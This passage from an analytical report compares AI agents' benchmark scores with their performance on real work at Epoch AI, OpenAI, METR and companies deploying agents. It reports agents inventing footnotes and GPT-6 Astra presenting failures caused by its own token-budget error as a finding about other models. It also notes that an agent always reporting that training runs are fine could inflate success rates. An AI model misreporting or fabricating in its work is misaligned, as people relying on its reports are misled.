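The choice would matter less if agents improved at about the same pace on all kinds of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) found something close to this in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Progress was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. But the study's roughly 6,000 tasks were all text-based and suitable for language models. The RLI's results suggest that progress is less even when the work includes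 sound, pictures and 3D models.

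## Trials and field results inside organisations

An organisation can test whether an agent can do its work by giving the agent some of that work and judging the results. The people judging know what they would accept from a colleague, and they often have a colleague's version for comparison. Epoch AI, OpenAI and METR have published results of this kind. These results come closer than most benchmarks to measuring criterion validity, because they record success on the job itself. But each covers a narrow range of work, and the choice of tasks can affect the results a lot.

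### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho argues that benchmark builders need tasks they can grade quickly and often, which pushes them towards tidy tasks with clear endings, unlike much of his own work. In February 2026 he picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it, and asked whether he would use the result.

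One task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. The model has more than 40 parameters, and its simulation can become unstable. Ho gave Claude Code the model's paper, the original page and a description of the graphs he wanted. He guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days. Claude Code quickly built a page that worked, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones, including much lower growth in world output. The page also lacked the feature for comparing two sets of parameters. A grader that checked only whether the page loaded and drew graphs would probably have passed it.

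Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write its own version of an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions and results and told it to look at earlier articles for style. The first draft had no graphs or links and skipped some of the questions. It also gave an explanation, without evidence, for why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch than repair it.

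The remaining task was the clerical work of moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy all the text at once and ended up reading it screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

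Some of this difficulty comes from using software designed for people. An agent that could send the article to Substack as data wouldn't have to select and paste anything. But the agent also got the content wrong, inventing footnotes when the real ones were in the document.

Ho then forecast when an agent would do each task well enough for him to use the result:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
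|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He finds writing an article much easier than rebuilding the web page, but he expects agents to manage the page sooner. Benchmarks gave him a usable forecast only for the page. Rebuilding it is a fairly well-defined software task, similar to those in the benchmark, so he could extrapolate from METR's time horizons. He saw no such trend for the article and relied on intuition.

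By then GPT-5.2 had already matched professionals on GDPval. The three failures Ho reported show that a good score there doesn't guarantee success at a particular office task, but they are far too few to show how often agents fail at a researcher's work. He deliberately chose tasks he expected to be hard. He was also the main judge, knew a model had produced each result, and in one case compared it with his own article. Someone with more time or practice might have got better work out of the same agents.

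### Why 65% is still a failure

Epoch AI has since turned the exercise into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October results for six models on five categories of work. Epoch's staff regularly do these tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. A rubric lists what Epoch expects of an employee's work, and the score is the percentage of items that the model's work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

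Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. On a rubric with 20 equally weighted items, a model with that score would meet 13, and someone would have to check all 20 to find and fix the other seven. Hong and colleagues report that if a person had submitted the work on these tasks, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items they meet may be the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A model might improve from 65% to 90% and still need a person to check everything, then need nobody after a slight further improvement. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores.

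As with GDPval, a flawed draft can still be useful if a person can check and fix it faster than they could do the job themselves. The rubric score doesn't measure this.

Models have already reached the required standard on one task, making basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is better evidence of usefulness than a high score would be, because Epoch's staff have to use the charts.

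Removing charts also makes the remaining scores harder to interpret. If charts had stayed in the test as a sixth category with full marks, an average of 65% would have been about 71%. And if Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the finding that no model can do any of the remaining tasks is partly a result of those removals. The list of removed tasks may turn out to be a better record of progress than the average score.

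### House style and errors of substance

A model can score lower on an organisation's own rubric because it lacks information about the organisation's habits. Ho found Claude's writing stilted and disliked that it described the survey's respondents near the end of the article. Another editor might have accepted both, but skipping survey questions and giving unsupported explanations would be faults in any publication.

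A pilot experiment in the October test led to a more serious error. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it set too low a limit on how much text they could process or produce (their token budget). As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own mistake had caused them.

Better formatting wouldn't have helped. If the agent had passed its results straight to another program instead of writing a report, they would still have included the false finding. That might have done more harm, because a human reader could have asked why so many answers were missing.

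Graphic design is harder to classify. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its style and asked for a graphic, but the model included too much information for the graphic to communicate well. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. Some of the difference may be house style, but clutter makes a chart hard to read, which is a much more serious fault than a slightly wrong colour.

Epoch's scores would be more useful to other organisations if they separated these faults. Suppose two models each miss seven items out of 20, so both score 65%. One mostly misses points of house style, which another company could ignore or fix with a page of instructions. The other mostly makes errors like the token budget, which that company would also face in its own work.

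### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch's own work. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

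The two measures had agreed more closely a month earlier. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which tied at 65% on Epoch's work tasks. Both companies' newer models then scored higher on the index, but only Anthropic's seems to have improved on the work tasks. That comparison assumes that Epoch used the same tasks and standards in both months.

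The gap in November may arise because the index averages over different strengths. In the October scores, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Two models can therefore have similar totals and suit different jobs. But those two models did equally well on Epoch's work, so averaging may not explain the gap.

Chance could also explain some of the gap. Suppose a model's score in each category typically varies by 15 points from one attempt to the next. With one attempt at each of five categories, a model's average would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive. Repeated attempts would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

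Six models are also too few to show how well the index predicts performance at Epoch in general. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could miss a fairly strong relationship. The November result suggests caution in choosing between two leading models based on a combined benchmark score, but it doesn't show that the index fails to separate strong models from weak ones.

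The result also depends on whose work sets the standard. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor, but no model did it as well as Epoch expects of an employee. A company that would otherwise hire a contractor might be satisfied with their work.

The research tasks exposed weaknesses that many benchmarks don't test for. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a problem for an agent that has to decide when its work is good enough, and for anyone who wants to replace Epoch's human graders with a model. Epoch's staff may also recognise a colleague's style in an unlabelled file, which could bias their grading.

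### Research tasks at OpenAI

Epoch AI has to set aside time to test agents, whereas OpenAI can study the work that its researchers give them every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates by how long a person would need:

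| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended more on the type of task than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

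That 25% would be hard to predict from coding benchmarks. Models score far higher on SWE-bench Verified, but its small bug fixes are a poor guide to work on specialised code inside an AI company. The 79% may also overstate the agents' ability. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports that everything is fine will usually be right, much as an agent that did nothing could pass some of tau-bench's airline tasks. A company would want to know how many of the real problems the agents caught.

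A task counts as a success here only if the agent finished it alone. An agent that saved hours of work but needed a researcher to answer one question would count as having failed, so the success rates can understate how useful the agents were. The rates are also estimates, and their accuracy depends on correctly judging which tasks the agents actually completed and how long a person would have taken.

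Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices could push the success rate either way. They probably avoid tasks they expect the agents to fail, which raises the rate. But as agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, which lowers it. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate the agents' progress. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could do something similar by running its October agents on a sample of the March tasks.

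Two months before these figures came out, OpenAI made the broader claim in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system succeeds, so the claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

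Spending is another sign of whether agents are useful. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest figure at $23,000. Researchers presumably wouldn't use agents this heavily if they got nothing from them. But OpenAI makes the models and doesn't pay list prices for them, so these figures don't show that another company would get its money's worth.

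### Checkable answers and judgement

METR's latest results look far better for agents than OpenAI's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

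OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the typical task in each band is near the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula for how success falls with task length gives OpenAI's agents a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's highest.

Several differences could contribute to this gap. METR's tasks come with everything an agent needs and an answer that a program can check, while a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work. OpenAI counts any human help as a failure. The times also aren't equivalent, because METR has often timed contractors, who may be slower than an employee who knows the code, and had to estimate how long its longest new tasks would take people.

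The rates of improvement are closer, with OpenAI's horizon doubling about every five months by the same rough calculation. That estimate uses only two points in time, and the March figure lies outside the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported. Still, it suggests that a benchmark may greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle at work but give a reasonable idea of how fast they are improving.

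METR also tested work that a program can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The gap in model performance between checkable work and work that needs judgement comes partly from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works well when a program can confirm that code runs or an answer is correct. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Most benchmark tasks are also checkable, so scores can rise faster than performance across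 a whole job.

The evaluation task measures success unusually directly, because the people who scored the designs also design evaluations for a living. But "useful" is a demanding standard, and METR's staff would surely also reject some of each other's ideas. Scoring human designs as a baseline, like the human patches in METR's maintainer study, would show how much of the failure is due to the models. It would also help to hide which designs came from a model, since researchers may have firm expectations about what AI can't do.

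The philosophy task has a different weakness. People have to decide which arguments deserve high marks, so a model may score badly because it reasons badly or because it disagrees with them. Neither task supports the claim that models have stopped improving at this kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on the hard-to-score tasks too.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

An agent's success rate on its own doesn't necessarily show whether it helps the person using it, who may know when to use it or may waste time on the tasks it fails. METR tested the effect of AI on people's work directly in a randomised controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models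 such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meanwhile, could pass the tests on about half of the SWE-bench tasks that METR later showed to maintainers.

The trial chose at random which tasks developers could do with AI, so they couldn't save the easy ones for it. This makes the trial stronger evidence than a survey or a count of merged code. Its scope was narrow, though, because the developers knew their large projects in detail and had less to gain from help than newcomers would. It also tested people working with AI, whereas SWE-bench tests an agent working alone. The result therefore shows that a good benchmark score didn't mean faster work for these developers, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark measured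 bug-fixing badly.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study whose data suggest that more recent models speed developers up rather than slow them down. METR doesn't trust the size of the effect, though, because some developers declined to take part and others kept certain tasks out of the study. These developers expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it.

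A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the other five, reducing the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI. The trial would find a saving of only about 14%, even with perfect random assignment.

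Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, and measuring the time per task can hide the time this saves. If a task takes two hours by hand, and one developer supervises three agents that each spend two hours on a task, the time per task is unchanged, but the developer finishes three tasks in two hours instead of six. Measuring the developer's total output would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to judge whether the three results are as good as three done by hand.

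METR has been looking for other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' logs. This analysis can cover far more work than a trial, but it doesn't measure what would have happened without AI. A METR study from November 2026 suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. The public version of the study is heavily redacted, so outsiders would find it difficult to check.

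### How companies judge the agents they use

Most companies that already use agents don't rely on benchmarks to find out whether they work. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in use or being piloted.

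"Measuring Agents in Production" found that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation, supplemented by methods such as AI judges. It also found that 75% of teams use no formal benchmarks and rely instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare results between users given different versions of a system.

Pan and colleagues attribute the 75% figure to a shortage of suitable benchmarks and the difficulty of making new ones. It doesn't mean that those teams tried benchmarks and found them misleading. One team they interviewed has an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. A public benchmark is unlikely to reflect the rules and records that matter there, and building a private one would take up the time of people who know them.

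A/B tests and expert feedback measure something close to what the company cares about, but both can mislead. Users may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and an expert who approves hundreds of requests may stop reading them carefully. The developers in METR's study misjudged even how AI tools affected their own working time. The survey has the same weakness on results, since 80% of respondents named higher productivity as a reason for using agents, which doesn't show that their productivity rose.

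These agents also work under closer supervision than agents in most benchmarks. In 68% of cases, they take at most ten steps before a person steps in. A benchmark that leaves an agent alone for hours would be a poor guide to how useful the agent is to such a company. It could understate the agent's usefulness, because a person at work would catch an early mistake, or overstate it, because the benchmark doesn't count that person's time.

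Most of the deployed systems also served people directly, with employees as the primary users of 52% and outside customers of 40%. Other software was the primary user of only about 8%. So most agents in this sample still had to produce output that people could read easily, such as a clear report or table. That could change as companies connect more agents directly to each other and to their databases.

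The sample isn't representative enough to give precise figures for the industry. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas. Every survey question was optional. Companies whose agents failed early had no deployed system to report, and those with embarrassing results had little reason to agree to an interview. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams work, not as precise percentages.

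The teams interviewed build their prompts, scaffolds and tests around the behaviour of a particular model, and a newer model can break them. For this reason, one team kept old models running alongside their replacements. A model that scores higher on a public benchmark with a standard scaffold may therefore do worse in a company's existing system, at least until someone rebuilds the system around it. The teams chose their models by testing the strongest available ones on their own work.
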